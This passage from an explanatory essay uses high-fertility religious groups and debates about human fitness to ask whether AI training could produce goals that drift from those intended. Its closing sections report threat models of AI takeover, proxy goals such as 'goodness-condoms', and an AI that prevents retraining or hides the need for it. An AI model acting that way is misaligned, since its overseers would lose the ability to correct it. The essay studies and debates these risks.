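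Neither minority would restore long-run growth unless its average woman had more than one daughter who stayed in the group. A minority with 2.6 children per woman and 70% retention has 0.91 such daughters per woman. That is more than the majority's 0.8, so the minority's share of the population rises, to about 22%, but both groups keep shrinking. Arenberg and colleagues warn about this possibility.

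Amish and Haredi families are far from that limit. Even with 4.3 children per woman, Haredim would keep growing unless more than half of their children left the community.

The example's weakest assumption is that nothing changes for two centuries. Some ways of living apart from the majority are possible only while a group is small. The Amish choose new settlements partly for affordable farmland and rural isolation, and they started 43 settlements in the year to June 2026, but a hundred million Amish couldn't all live that way. Haredi families depend partly on public money. Cahaner and Malach report that 54% of Haredi men have jobs and that the average Haredi household pays a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households do. Regev and Miletzky think that cuts in child allowances may have contributed to the fall in Haredi births after 2003. As these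 groups grow, the land and subsidies available per family are likely to shrink, and fertility or retention will probably fall before either group becomes a majority. This is a guess, but it fits what happened to the Hutterites.

### A norm can spread genes without anyone wanting it to

Genes can't explain why these families became large. Among Haredim of the Lithuanian tradition, one of the main branches, fertility doubled from 3.7 children per woman in 1955 to 7.4 in 2000. Fertility is only modestly heritable, so natural selection would need dozens of generations to double it. Over those 45 years, a way of life spread in which men study the Torah full time and large families are the ideal. Where people live also seems to matter. Haredi women average 7.1 children in Modi'in Illit, a mostly Lithuanian-tradition city, and 3.4 in Tel Aviv, although couples who want fewer children may choose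 to live in Tel Aviv.

The norm nevertheless changes which genes become common. If parents teach their children that married couples should accept every child who comes, and most of the children keep this rule, then after a few generations many more people will follow it and carry the founders' genes, including genes that have nothing to do with fertility. Murphy notes that geneticists study the inheritance of family size partly because it can make a rare inherited disease more common. The people who follow the rule have high genetic fitness in the strict sense, even if none of them cares about it.

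Some sects have had rules that discourage births. The Shakers, a Protestant sect with several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, required everyone to be celibate. They were presumably as devout as the Amish, but they could grow only through converts and adopted children, and they have almost died out. The disappearance of sects like the Shakers is part of the reason that many of the old, strict sects that survive today have large families.

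The share of people descended from a group can also exceed the share who belong to it. In the first example above, 64% of people belong to the minority in the seventh generation, and another 17% descend from someone who left it. In the second example, the minority never exceeds half the population. But if the two groups didn't intermarry, nearly everyone would eventually descend from the minority's founders and carry their genes, because the original majority keeps dwindling and people who leave the minority take its place.

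Selection might also change the people inside such a group, though not necessarily towards wanting more children. A commenter discussing *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* argued that the Amish may be undergoing selection for conformity and attachment to the community. Suppose the inclination to stay is roughly normally distributed among children, and the 15% least inclined to stay leave. Those who remain would then average 0.27 standard deviations above the mean for all the children. If the inclination had a heritability of 0.3, which is only a guess, about 13% of the next generation would leave instead of 15%. Anderson says that fewer Amish seem to have left in recent years, but a better local economy or stricter parents could have had the same effect.

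Some evidence suggests inherited differences within these groups. Murphy cites a study of Hutterite family trees in which the correlation between parents' and sons' family sizes was 0.31, more than twice the typical figure for modern countries. Hutterites share a religion, a standard of living and, in the period studied, an objection to birth control, so differences in wealth or belief can't easily explain the result. Some families may have conceived more easily or married younger because of their genes or family habits.

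### What do the parents want?

The evidence mostly suggests that parents in these communities have large families for reasons other than wanting many descendants as an end in itself. If they did want that, they would be the best example yet of people who pursue something close to fitness.

Regev and Miletzky trace the Haredi ideal of a large family to the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply" and to the belief that a large extended family is the foundation of communal life. The community makes this ideal easier to follow by expecting couples to marry young, and parents often help them buy an apartment. But Haredi couples also weigh children against other things. Regev and Miletzky link the recent decline in births to housing prices, the cost of living and women's more demanding jobs, much the same pressures that other families face.

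Haredi women in the United States probably use contraception. N-IUSSP's *Fertility and nuptiality of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States* compares Haredi wives with historical populations that had no birth control. The wives' birth rates were 32% lower at ages 25 to 29 and 49% lower at 40 to 44. A couple who wanted as many descendants as possible and could count on help from relatives would have little reason to stop early.

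Stone and colleagues also looked for signs that Amish couples stop having children once they reach the number they want. When couples do this, wives have unusually few births in their late thirties and forties. Amish wives in general showed slight signs of this pattern, but Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who lived on farms without a telephone showed none. At that group's birth rates, a woman married throughout her fertile years would have about 11 children.

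These strict families come as close to maximal reproduction as any in the modern world, but they almost always have children within marriage. In the Amish directories, 0.4% of births were to unmarried women, and teenage birth rates were lower than in the country as a whole. Amish women marry at about 21, so most go several fertile years without having children. Someone who cared about descendants above all would object to the rule against having children before marriage. The Amish follow it, as they follow the rules on telephones and schooling, and the most natural explanation is that they are trying to live as their church asks.

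That explanation isn't settled. Anderson told Penn State that researchers still have no rigorous account of why Amish families stayed large while nearly all other American families shrank. Little schooling, early marriage, children's usefulness on a farm and limited contact with outsiders could all contribute, and none of them requires a wish for descendants.

How high-fertility groups treat people who leave may show whether members care more about spreading their genes or their faith. Parents who cared most about their genes would prefer a son who leaves the Amish and has four children to a son who stays and has none. Stone and colleagues write that most high-fertility groups shun or isolate relatives who leave to some degree, though practice varies widely among the Amish. This suggests that many members care more about whether their descendants keep the faith than about how many they have.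 The evidence isn't conclusive, because the threat of shunning may also increase the number of descendants by keeping other children in a community where they will have larger families. Asking parents which of the two sons they would prefer would be better evidence of their motives than birth rates are.

Some parents surely take pleasure in having dozens of grandchildren. In a 2002 Finnish survey, people in Oulu, the province where Laestadians are strongest, had the highest ideal number of children in the country. But wanting five or six children, like seeking treatment at a fertility clinic, is little evidence of wanting to pass on one's genes.

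### Secular pronatalists

In 2025 and 2026, a small secular movement in the United States and Europe also attracted attention by calling for larger families. Its members, who call themselves pronatalists, mostly argue that a shrinking population is economically and socially dangerous. Some also hope their own children will inherit their values. A person who has a fifth child to help prevent population decline is acting on a belief about society, and would presumably be just as glad if another family had the child instead. Someone who wants their own descendants to outnumber other people's comes closer to pursuing fitness.

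The pronatalist movement has no directories like those of the Amish, and most of its children are too young to have chosen a family size, so there are no useful figures for its fertility or retention. If pronatalists average four children, more than half of those children would have to have equally large families for the group to grow without converts. In the general population, children follow their parents' family size far less closely than that. Secular parents also start from a lower average. *Religion and Fertility* reports that in Finland, women with no religious affiliation had 1.63 children, compared with 2.00 for members of the state church. The Amish and Haredim keep most of their children with the help of separate schools, shared rules and neighbours who live the same way. A scattered group of families who agree about birth rates has none of these, and its children will grow up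 among people who have one or two children.

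## How large is the miss, and by what measure?

An Amish mother of six has three times as many children as a mother of two, but about one-ninetieth as many as the most prolific Dutch sperm donor. Whether either woman falls short of genetic fitness, and by how much, depends on what we count and whom we compare her with. Jacob Cannell and TekhneMakre, who disagreed about what prolific donors prove, also debated this broader question in 2023. They largely agreed on the facts, but Cannell saw a great success and TekhneMakre saw a failure.

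### Humans as an evolutionary success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, scores whole species instead of individuals. Extinction gets 0, and a typical great ape species gets 1, which he calls a mild success. Humans get over 10,000. He gives no counts of apes, but Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) puts the human population at 8.30 billion, so his ratio holds if a typical great ape species has fewer than 830,000 members. It very probably has fewer, since all the other great apes are endangered.

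Cannell thinks that only this score matters, and that Soares is criticising a detail of the design when he uses the example of condoms. He argues that a mind that only calculated its own fitness would probably have done badly. People instead have many overlapping desires, which can fail in most individuals without harming the species. He defines a real failure as an intelligent species losing interest in reproducing and dying out. As evidence that this hasn't happened before, he points out that archaeologists have found no ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilizations.

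The missing ruins are weak evidence, though. In the discussion below the essay, Cannell listed three possible explanations for them: such failures are rare, intelligent species are rare, or intelligent species soon leave biology behind. He favoured a mixture of the last two, neither of which implies that failures are rare. We also know of only one species that has built a technological civilization, and we could not be discussing the matter if it had died out.

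Measuring success by number of individuals is also open to question. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a short LessWrong essay, points out that the winner by that measure is probably *Pelagibacter communis*, an ocean bacterium with about 10²⁸ members, or more than a billion billion for every human. Trees win by total mass, and algae and grasses by the energy that flows through them. A commenter proposed measuring the energy a species controls, including through power stations and engines, which puts humans first. But nobody has a reason to prefer that measure unless they already think humans ought to win.

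### How a gene can spread while its species shrinks

TekhneMakre's main objection was that fitness is relative, so natural selection doesn't favour large totals. They gave two imaginary genes as an example. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes every member, including carriers, reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than other members, but each copy of B makes every member reproduce slightly more.

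Suppose that two surviving children per couple keep the population steady and that children inherit gene A intact. Carriers have 5% more children than non-carriers, but A also reduces everyone's number of children, by 5% if half the population carries it and by 10% if everyone does. When half the population carries A, non-carriers average 1.90 children and carriers 1.995, so A's share rises from 50% to 51.2% in one generation even though the population is shrinking. Once everyone carries A, couples average 1.89 children and the population falls by 5.5% per generation.

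Gene B has effects of the same size in the opposite directions. When half the population carries B, non-carriers average 2.10 children and carriers average 1.995, the same as carriers of A did. This time the population is growing, but B's share falls to 48.7%, and the gene will eventually disappear. Selection therefore keeps A, which reduces the species' numbers, and removes B, which would have increased them.

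Something like gene A exists in nature. Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives a biology textbook's example of a bush that grows plenty of fruit. Some of the bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which die and leave more water and nutrients for the new trees. When only trees are left, they shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did because it has to spend energy on its trunk.

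Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups. A species consists of many local populations that interbreed only to some extent, so if gene A spreads through one of them, that population shrinks and its neighbours can replace it. He added that organisms have evolved defences against genes that copy themselves at the expense of the rest of the body, which suggests that selection at the higher level has some effect. TekhneMakre didn't deny this but replied that the vast majority of the selection that shaped humans took place within populations.

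TekhneMakre has the better case on this point. Selection between individuals usually works much faster than selection between populations, because individuals die in every generation and whole populations seldom die out. Biologists had a similar argument about birds. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, recount that researchers before David Lack thought birds in dangerous places laid more eggs to preserve the species. Lack objected that any bird that reproduced below its own best rate would soon lose out to its neighbours. A commenter on another LessWrong essay, *Does natural selection, in general, really go by inclusive relative reproductive fitness?*, says that growth in absolute numbers is a concept from ecology, not from evolution.

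### What the size of the population measures

As with chickens, a large population is weak evidence of what its members want. Small differences in family size produce a very large population if they last. A population that grows ten-thousandfold in 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, has to grow by only 2.3% per generation, which means couples average 2.05 surviving children instead of 2. In a stable ape population, each female leaves about two surviving offspring, so a typical human mother and a typical ape mother could have had nearly the same reproductive success throughout that period.

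For most of the past, food probably limited human numbers more than how many children people wanted. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) note that most of the forager groups anthropologists have studied grew by 1–3% a year, a rate that would turn 100 people into billions in under 2,000 years. Archaeological estimates of long-run growth are far lower, often below 0.1% a year. They think that forager populations grew quickly and then crashed, while the food available where they lived set the average. If that is right, farming could have multiplied the number of humans without anyone wanting a larger family, and Cannell's score mostly reflects how much food people learned to produce.

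The score also responds very slowly to what people do now. One commenter who sided with Cannell relied on a world fertility rate of 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 needed for a stable population. That argument is out of date if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that the world has dropped below replacement. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they fitted a model to 236 countries and found that 219 had their own downward trends, none of which were levelling off.

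The population is still growing because so many people are young. The UN (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056. If women then averaged 1.6 children indefinitely, below the 2.1 needed for replacement, each generation would be 24% smaller than the last. Even so, the population would take 34 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to fall ten-thousandfold. By Cannell's measure, humans would outscore a typical ape for nearly all of that time, even though no generation would be replacing itself.

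### Where Cannell and TekhneMakre ended

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, the dialogue that followed the essay, TekhneMakre conceded that selection has no goals for the long-run future, and so stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution. TekhneMakre instead used the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a powerful process selects for one result and produces a planner that pursues another. TekhneMakre still held that humans are such a case, and that the original argument about AI holds under the new wording.

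Cannell did not change his view. He argued that nobody can directly measure how far the goals of human brains differ from fitness, but that the net effect is visible. For about 10,000 years people have reshaped the world to suit their desires, and their numbers have soared, so he concluded that any mismatch must have been insignificant.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a large gain can still be far below what was possible. An investor who doubles her money when she could have multiplied it by ten ends up with a fifth of what she could have had. Cannell's evidence rules out a mismatch severe enough to wipe people out, but it puts no limit on the number of descendants they have passed up.

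The two also disagreed about whether an individual's reasons matter. Cannell observed that in many species most individuals never reproduce, and that selection works the same way whether an animal died young or chose not to breed. TekhneMakre kept to the test that had excluded Elon Musk, which was whether a person would have had more children by trying. Cannell is right about selection, but we need TekhneMakre's test to find out what people pursue. TekhneMakre also argued that technology serves almost any purpose and that population growth was a by-product of technology, so people's goals are clearest when they have enough power to choose. Cannell thought that calling the growth temporary assumed the failure TekhneMakre was trying to prove. But birth rates have already been falling for decades, so their decline is not just a prediction.

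Cannell's defence also depends on averaging over many people. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* asked about a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximizing their descendants. Cannell conceded that he would not expect success in that case.

### Sotala's many desires

Sotala doubts that we should measure people against fitness at all. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding moths because he likes pale ones. He lets all the pale moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each copy of the gene variant for paleness in the old generation then leaves 45 copies in the new one, while each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly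 he favoured pale moths. He was breeding for paleness, and it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness.

Sotala thinks the same is true of natural selection, which favours different traits at different times. English moths grew darker when soot blackened the trees and paler again when the air cleared. In humans, selection favoured many desires, including those for sex, for children of one's own, and for the safety of children, including other people's. It also favoured many desires that have little to do with children, such as the desire to make art. People still have all of these desires, so he thinks they mostly still want what selection made their ancestors want.

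A commenter who defended the analogy with AI replied that the wild moths differ from Sotala's. A breeder can pick a colour at random and arrange for moths of that colour to have more offspring. In the wild, dark moths became common because they survived and reproduced better on sooty trees. The favoured colour changed, but survival and reproduction determined it both times, so the commenter thought it reasonable to treat them as what selection was for.

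Another weakness of Sotala's standard is that people can hardly fail to meet it. Someone who lives on sweets, has no children and spends every evening on video games is acting on evolved desires for sugar, competence and stories, so by this standard he has not departed from what selection favoured. Sotala has good evidence that people's desires have changed little, but Yudkowsky, in his account of adaptation-executors, also says that people keep their old desires. The dispute is about what those desires lead to in new surroundings.

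### A weak claim and a strong one

In his reply to the same commenter, Sotala separated two claims that he thought his essay had conflated. He accepted the weak claim, that a desire persists when its consequences change, so behaviour may drift from its original function by some unknown amount. He rejected the strong claim, that humans have become completely divorced from what selection favoured and that we should therefore expect an AI's behaviour to deviate from its intended goal until it is practically unrecognizable. His reason was that most people still want children and take deliberate steps to have them.

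The commenter answered that the weak claim was sufficient on its own. Some drives, such as the one to breathe, leave almost no choice about how to satisfy them. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, give very little guidance about what to do, so people work out the means for themselves, and the means can change suddenly when circumstances do. For nearly all of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how. Then, within a few generations, people set up international organizations, manufactured vaccines and wiped out smallpox. The drives behind this were old, though an outside observer might have thought that humans had acquired a new one.

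Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the eradication of smallpox. If someone had told them about magic that destroyed a disease forever, they might have cheered. To him this suggests that old desires stay recognizable even when they produce new behaviour.

He is probably right about that, but a desire can stay recognizable while its effect on fitness changes a great deal. A medieval peasant would understand a couple in Helsinki who love their only child and want her to do well at school, but would also notice that they had only one. So the fact that people's desires are recognizable supports Sotala against the strong claim. The weak claim leaves open how far behaviour has drifted, and to learn that we have to count descendants.

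### Comparing people with what they could have done

Measuring the miss by number of children requires a benchmark. The most extreme is the donor with 550 children, and a man with two has 0.4% as many. A commenter on Sotala's essay used this kind of comparison to argue that the miss is huge. He told readers that they could gain "much more than 10,000%" in fitness by donating sperm, while giving up almost nothing. For a man with two children, 10,000% more would mean 202 children.

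This comparison measures one man's opportunity if everyone else carries on as before. It can't describe the average man, because every child has one father and one mother. According to Statistics Times, the world has 4.17 billion males and 4.13 billion females, so men's average number of children has to be close to women's. If women average 2.25 children, at most about one man in 250 can have 550, and only if all the other men have none. The same limit applies to relative fitness, which always averages 1 across a population. If every man tried equally hard to be a prolific donor, the typical man would gain nothing.

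The donor's total also exaggerates what most men could expect. If a sperm bank accepts 5% of applicants and its average donor has 25 children, a random man who applied could expect 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 more children. If he already had two, that would raise his fitness by about 60%, which is still a large gain for the effort of filling in a form and perhaps making weekly visits. A man who knew that the bank would accept him could expect to go from 2 children to 27. Private donation might bring him more, but only if enough women chose him.

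For women, a better benchmark is the number of births without birth control. According to *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, women in developing countries had about six births each in the 1950s, when hardly anybody there used birth control. The current world average of 2.25 is 38% of that, which suggests a miss of 62%. For the United States, at 1.57, the miss would be 74%.

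But births are a poor measure when many children die. Among the forager groups sampled in *Habitat suitability and the genetic structure of human populations*, women had between 2.6 and 8.0 births, with a median of about 4.3. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* estimates that forager mothers had about four children, of whom about half survived and reproduced. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* similarly estimates that at least half of children died before maturity. A forager woman therefore left about two children who grew up. The average woman today has 2.25 children and loses few of them, so she leaves slightly more, and by this measure there is no miss compared with her distant ancestors.

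She falls short only of what she could achieve now. Amish and Haredi women have access to modern medicine and average about six children, nearly all of whom grow up. When child deaths fell, people who wanted as many descendants as possible would have kept having six children and raised all six to adulthood. Most of the world has instead had fewer births, as people would if they wanted two or three living children.

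The Uppsala study found no penalty for large families that would make six children a poor benchmark. Research on child survival before modern birth control mostly agrees. Of the studies that Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed, only one found that mothers with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children than mothers with somewhat smaller families.

They also give a reason not to expect anyone to maximize fitness perfectly. The effects of a choice on fitness may take several generations to appear, so every organism has to rely on imperfect proxies. Even a woman who wanted as many descendants as possible would have to guess whether having a seventh child was worth the risk to her own health and to her other six children.

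| Comparison | Figures | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|
| Man with two children, and the most prolific known Dutch donor | 2 and 550 children | 0.4% |
| Man with two children, and the same man as an accepted donor | 2 and 27 children | 7% |
| Man with two children, and the same man if he applied to a sperm bank | 2 and 3.25 expected children | 62% |
| Average woman today, and a woman without birth control in the 1950s | 2.25 and 6 births | 38% |
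| Average woman today, and a forager woman | just over 2 and about 2 surviving children | about 100% |
| Humans, and a typical great ape species | 8.3 billion and under 830,000 members | over 10,000 times as many |

The comparison with a woman without birth control is the most useful for judging how ordinary people behave. Nearly all fertile couples could have more children than they do, without a clinic's approval or a stranger's consent. A whole population could also reach six children per woman, so the comparison doesn't depend on other people having fewer. It is inexact because it treats every child short of six as a choice, although some women can't conceive and others have no partner or too little money.

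### What people aim at

Measuring fitness-seeking by conscious aims gives a different result again. Participants in the discussion of Cannell's essay agreed that somebody, somewhere, probably understands inclusive fitness and wants to maximize their own. Hardly anyone else does. Cannell objected that requiring the modern concept, which didn't exist until 1964, is pedantic. He thinks a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was explicitly pursuing fitness as far as anyone could at the time, and so were noblemen obsessed with bloodlines.

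Such people do come closer than someone who only wants sex. But by this looser standard we would also have to count parents who put everything into one child's success, even though they leave fewer descendants as a result. Cannell's own hopes also fit awkwardly with his argument. He wrote that he was about to have a child, for reasons he couldn't yet fully explain, and that he hoped people would eventually do something other than multiply forever. TekhneMakre replied that this hope itself departed from what selection favours, and reported revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre.

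The table lists these aims alongside the other measures. The estimates for separating cases are based on the choices of fertility patients, adopters and donors, few of whom are typical of the population.

| Measure | Main evidence | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious aim | Almost nobody names more copies of their genes as a goal, though many want a child who is biologically theirs | Nearly total |
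| Behaviour in separating cases | Many infertile couples try hard for a genetic child but accept a donor's egg or sperm after failure; most men never try to donate | Partial for couples who want a child, large for men who could donate |
| Offspring against opportunity | Women average 38% as many births as women without birth control, and small families don't produce more descendants later | About 60% for the average woman, over 90% for a man whom a sperm bank would accept |
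| Total numbers | Humans outnumber a typical great ape species more than 10,000 to one | None so far, though the population may start to shrink between the 2050s and the 2080s |

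## Does a partial miss in humans make a severe miss in AI less likely?

The average woman today has 38% as many births as women had without birth control, but an AI with a miss of the same size might not give people 38% of what they care about. Fitness is a count of gene copies, so two children contribute half as much as four, even if their mother wanted them for other reasons. The things people care about don't add up so simply. An AI that gave everyone health, wealth and entertainment, but no say in their own lives, might leave them with much less than three-quarters of a good future.

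People regularly trade off fitness against other things, such as art and good food. Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that if an AI traded off goodness in the same way, the future would not be particularly good.

### The argument that a little care is not enough

Soares argues that caring about something close to a goal can stop serving the goal when conditions change. Parents' love for their children has long helped spread the parents' genes, but Soares thinks that love would survive even if the children gave up their genomes. Similarly, he expects an AI's care for goodness to stop serving goodness. He imagines the AI inventing "goodness-condoms", which would give it whatever it had learned to like about goodness without producing any good.

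In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that AIs might care about people a little and leave them something. They argue that proxies move further from the original goal as technology improves, with birth control as an early step and their imagined DNA replacement as a later one. In their view, an AI with a little friendliness would eventually find its own equivalents of these and pursue "only a pointless shadow" of what people wanted.

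They also consider the possibility that, among many different AIs, a few might happen to care about humans. They think that even then, the AIs would take nearly all the resources in the universe and perhaps keep some people in a small preserve, and they expect the actual outcome to be far worse.

More hopeful people reply that an AI will have a finite mind and will live among other intelligent creatures who need to understand and trust it. They think similar pressures made humans fair, honest and cooperative. If those pressures shaped an AI the same way, it could have strange tastes and still treat people well, just as parents can live happily with children whose interests they don't share. Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human niceness came from, but leaves his argument for another essay.

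His claim that small differences in values grow into large ones also drew an objection from a commenter called TurnTrout, who imagined a copy of himself that was identical except that it also valued coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it. If even small differences became disastrous once somebody gained enough power, TurnTrout should be afraid of a future run by this copy. That seems absurd, because however rich the copy became, it would still want only about $40 worth of coffee a month.

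### Dividing a fortune between two aims

A small model shows when a minor aim survives growing wealth. Suppose an agent has resources *R*. It spends *x* on fitness and the remaining *R* − *x* on everything else, and it gives fitness a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the spending on an aim adds the same benefit, and the agent maximizes

*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(*R* − *x*).

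At the best split, one more unit of resources brings the same benefit whichever aim it goes to, so *w* ÷ *x* = (1 − *w*) ÷ (*R* − *x*), which gives *x* = *wR*. An agent that gives fitness a weight of 10% spends 10% of its resources on fitness, however rich it becomes.

If returns are linear, the thousandth unit brings as much benefit as the first, and the agent maximizes

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(*R* − *x*).

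Each unit spent on fitness now adds *w*, and each unit spent on other things adds 1 − *w*. So if *w* is 10%, or even 49%, the agent spends nothing on fitness.

TurnTrout's coffee drinker fits neither formula, because his desire for coffee soon runs out while his other desires don't. We can represent this with logarithmic returns for fitness and linear returns for everything else. The best choice is then *x* = *w* ÷ (1 − *w*), which doesn't depend on *R* as long as *R* is at least that large. The table shows the spending on fitness for a weight of 10%.

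| Total resources | Logarithmic returns for both | Linear returns for both | Logarithmic for fitness, linear for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.11 |

The same weight can therefore lead to a constant share, to nothing, or to a fixed amount that becomes a negligible share. If an AI cared slightly about people, a constant share of a galaxy would be enormous. A fixed amount might still be enough for everyone alive to live comfortably, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and an AI could use the rest. With linear returns, the AI wouldn't give up even that billionth.

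### Which case do people resemble?

If returns are logarithmic and each child has a fixed cost, people who become twice as rich should have twice as many children. Something like this happened on Ifaluk, where men with salaries had about twice as many children as ordinary men. It has not happened worldwide. A chart in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows births per woman falling in every region between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialized regions, they fell from about three or four to two or fewer, while incomes rose several times over.

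But the cost of a child hasn't stayed fixed, because time away from work costs more when wages are higher. If that cost rises in proportion to income, an agent with logarithmic returns keeps spending the same share of its income on children and has the same number of them. Small families in rich countries could therefore come from spending a constant share of income on increasingly expensive children, or from a desire that one or two children satisfy.

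Billionaires help distinguish these explanations, because they can pay other people to put in nearly all the time a child takes. If a man with $1 billion gave the number of his genetic children a weight of just 1%, with logarithmic returns, he would spend $10 million on having and raising them. Even at $1 million per child for a surrogate, nannies and schools, that would pay for ten children. Hardly any billionaires do this, so most seem either to give extra descendants a weight well below 1% or to want a few children and then stop.

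Linear returns also describe most people badly. If people valued each additional descendant as much as the last, they would put everything into descendants or nothing, but the typical person has a small family and many other interests. Prolific sperm donors may come closest to valuing descendants this way, though their unlimited desire could be for gratitude or sex instead.

On balance, people behave most like TurnTrout's coffee drinker. They want roughly a fixed number of children, and they spend a smaller share of their resources on leaving descendants as they grow richer. This is only weak evidence about how an AI would behave. Human desires may be limited because a body can use only so much food and a parent can look after only so many children. An AI trained to raise a score might have no such limits, or its developers might build some in.

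The model also assumes that the agent cares about fitness itself. If people care about their children instead, their fitness also depends on *e*, the amount of fitness produced by each unit they spend on children. Parents lower *e* when, for example, they pay for language lessons for the children they have instead of having another child. An agent with logarithmic returns ends up with *e* × *w* × *R* units of fitness. If its wealth doubles while *e* falls by three-quarters, its fitness halves, even though it still spends the same share on its children.

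So the argument that a little care is not enough depends on technology pushing *e* towards zero, as the DNA replacement would, and not on linear returns. Technology has so far pushed *e* in both directions. Contraception and long educations lowered it, but medicine raised it by keeping children alive, and sperm injection raised it for men who could not otherwise have had genetic children. Parents welcomed the advances that raised it because they wanted living children who were their own. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nothing keeps a proxy tied to the original goal, but the human record doesn't show that each new technology weakens the connection between them.

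### Is AI training enough like evolution?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks we can learn nothing about AI's goals from how closely people pursue fitness. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he accepts that human values are almost totally misaligned with fitness, but attributes this to a feature of evolution that AI training lacks.

Natural selection changes genomes, which set how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then forms its values by learning during a single lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in twenty years (two per second), while selection acts once in that time. When the person dies, everything they learned is lost except what they passed on through culture. Selection therefore influenced people's values only slowly and indirectly. AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which directly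 changes the system that ends up with the values. It makes many small adjustments to a network's internal connections, each chosen to improve the network's results.

Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars sometimes explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers can avoid using landmines, so they needn't worry that their own cars share a general tendency to explode. Similarly, he argues, AI developers have no reason to create a learner with billions of times more computing effort than the process supervising it, and then leave it to run unchecked.

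In the discussion of *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, James Payor answered that gradient descent is as blind as evolution in the way that matters, because a network has no separate part for values that training could adjust. Training keeps whichever small changes improve the results, and the outcome may be just as messy. Pope replied that his point was about the two levels, not about how blind each process is.

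The two levels, genome and lifetime learning, probably made the human miss larger, but a miss can happen without them. Training adjusted the 2022 CoinRun agent's network directly, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Direct access to the network lets developers correct a bad motive once it produces bad results, but it doesn't help while good and bad motives earn the same score.

Pope's other main objection is to the way researchers often describe humans, as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. Pope points out that each person alive today learns from birth in modern surroundings. Comparing ancient and modern humans therefore means comparing two training runs that used the same design in different environments, which tells us little about how one trained system would behave if its environment changed.

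This is a good objection to comparisons between hunter-gatherers and modern city-dwellers, but some people did go from an old environment to a new one as adults. Many of the women who first took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so they already had their desires when it arrived, and they used it to have fewer children. Pope would answer that people keep learning from rewards throughout their lives, so even these women were still in training. An AI would differ from them in this respect only if it stopped learning when its developers released it.

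A further difference is that human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to it. Pope compares instilling that desire to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only change the shape of the fuselage before takeoff. Payor disagreed, saying that ancestors did have suitable concepts, such as "multitude of my descendants" or the power of their family, and he counts some of these among his own values. Pope granted that such concepts existed and noted that people are more likely to value them than fitness itself, which fits the evidence on parents who want a child of their own flesh and blood. This also gives some reason for optimism about AI, which learns a great deal about human values from its training text, although a system can understand what people want without wanting it too.

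### Can developers train for the unexpected?

Natural selection could only work with conditions that occurred. The blogger Matthew Adelstein points out that AI developers, by contrast, can deliberately train for unfamiliar conditions. If they suspect that an agent has learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin, they can move the coin during training. This should prevent many of the simpler misses.

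It works only for conditions that developers can think of. Steven Byrnes's review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), describes how people created unfamiliar conditions for themselves by generating ideas, keeping the ones that made sense and building on them for generations. The results included birth control, video games and ice cream, none of which were available to their ancestors. An AI that could do the same would keep creating options that its developers had never included in its training.

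Byrnes also thinks Pope's account of human progress is incomplete. Pope emphasizes that people pass knowledge on to each other, which language models can already do. Byrnes adds that people can judge whether an idea is coherent even without an experiment or answer sheet. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. He argues that an AI with this ability could move far beyond existing human knowledge without anyone supplying new data.

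Pope expects methods for shaping an AI's goals to keep working as AI improves. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and doesn't expect any of the advances to make any of the methods fail catastrophically. This is more reassuring about improvements made by people, who can test each one before making the next, than about a system that makes its own discoveries with little supervision. Byrnes attributes much of the disagreement to how much independence each side expects AIs to have.

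Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is not a great analogy for AI training. He proposes one he thinks is better, finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in it, and is still mostly pessimistic. So someone can reject the evolutionary argument without becoming an optimist.

Developers can also retrain a system after they notice a miss. Shoshannah Tekofsky, commenting on Soares's essay, argued that people look bad at pursuing fitness mainly because their environment has changed too fast, and that selection would favour a stronger desire for children if conditions stayed stable long enough. Thomas Kwa replied that an AI might not go through further selection. Tekofsky's comparison is encouraging for today's systems, since developers can retrain a model in weeks, while evolution needs many generations. Kwa's worry applies to an AI capable enough to prevent retraining or hide the need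 for it.

### Experiments in which two goals come apart

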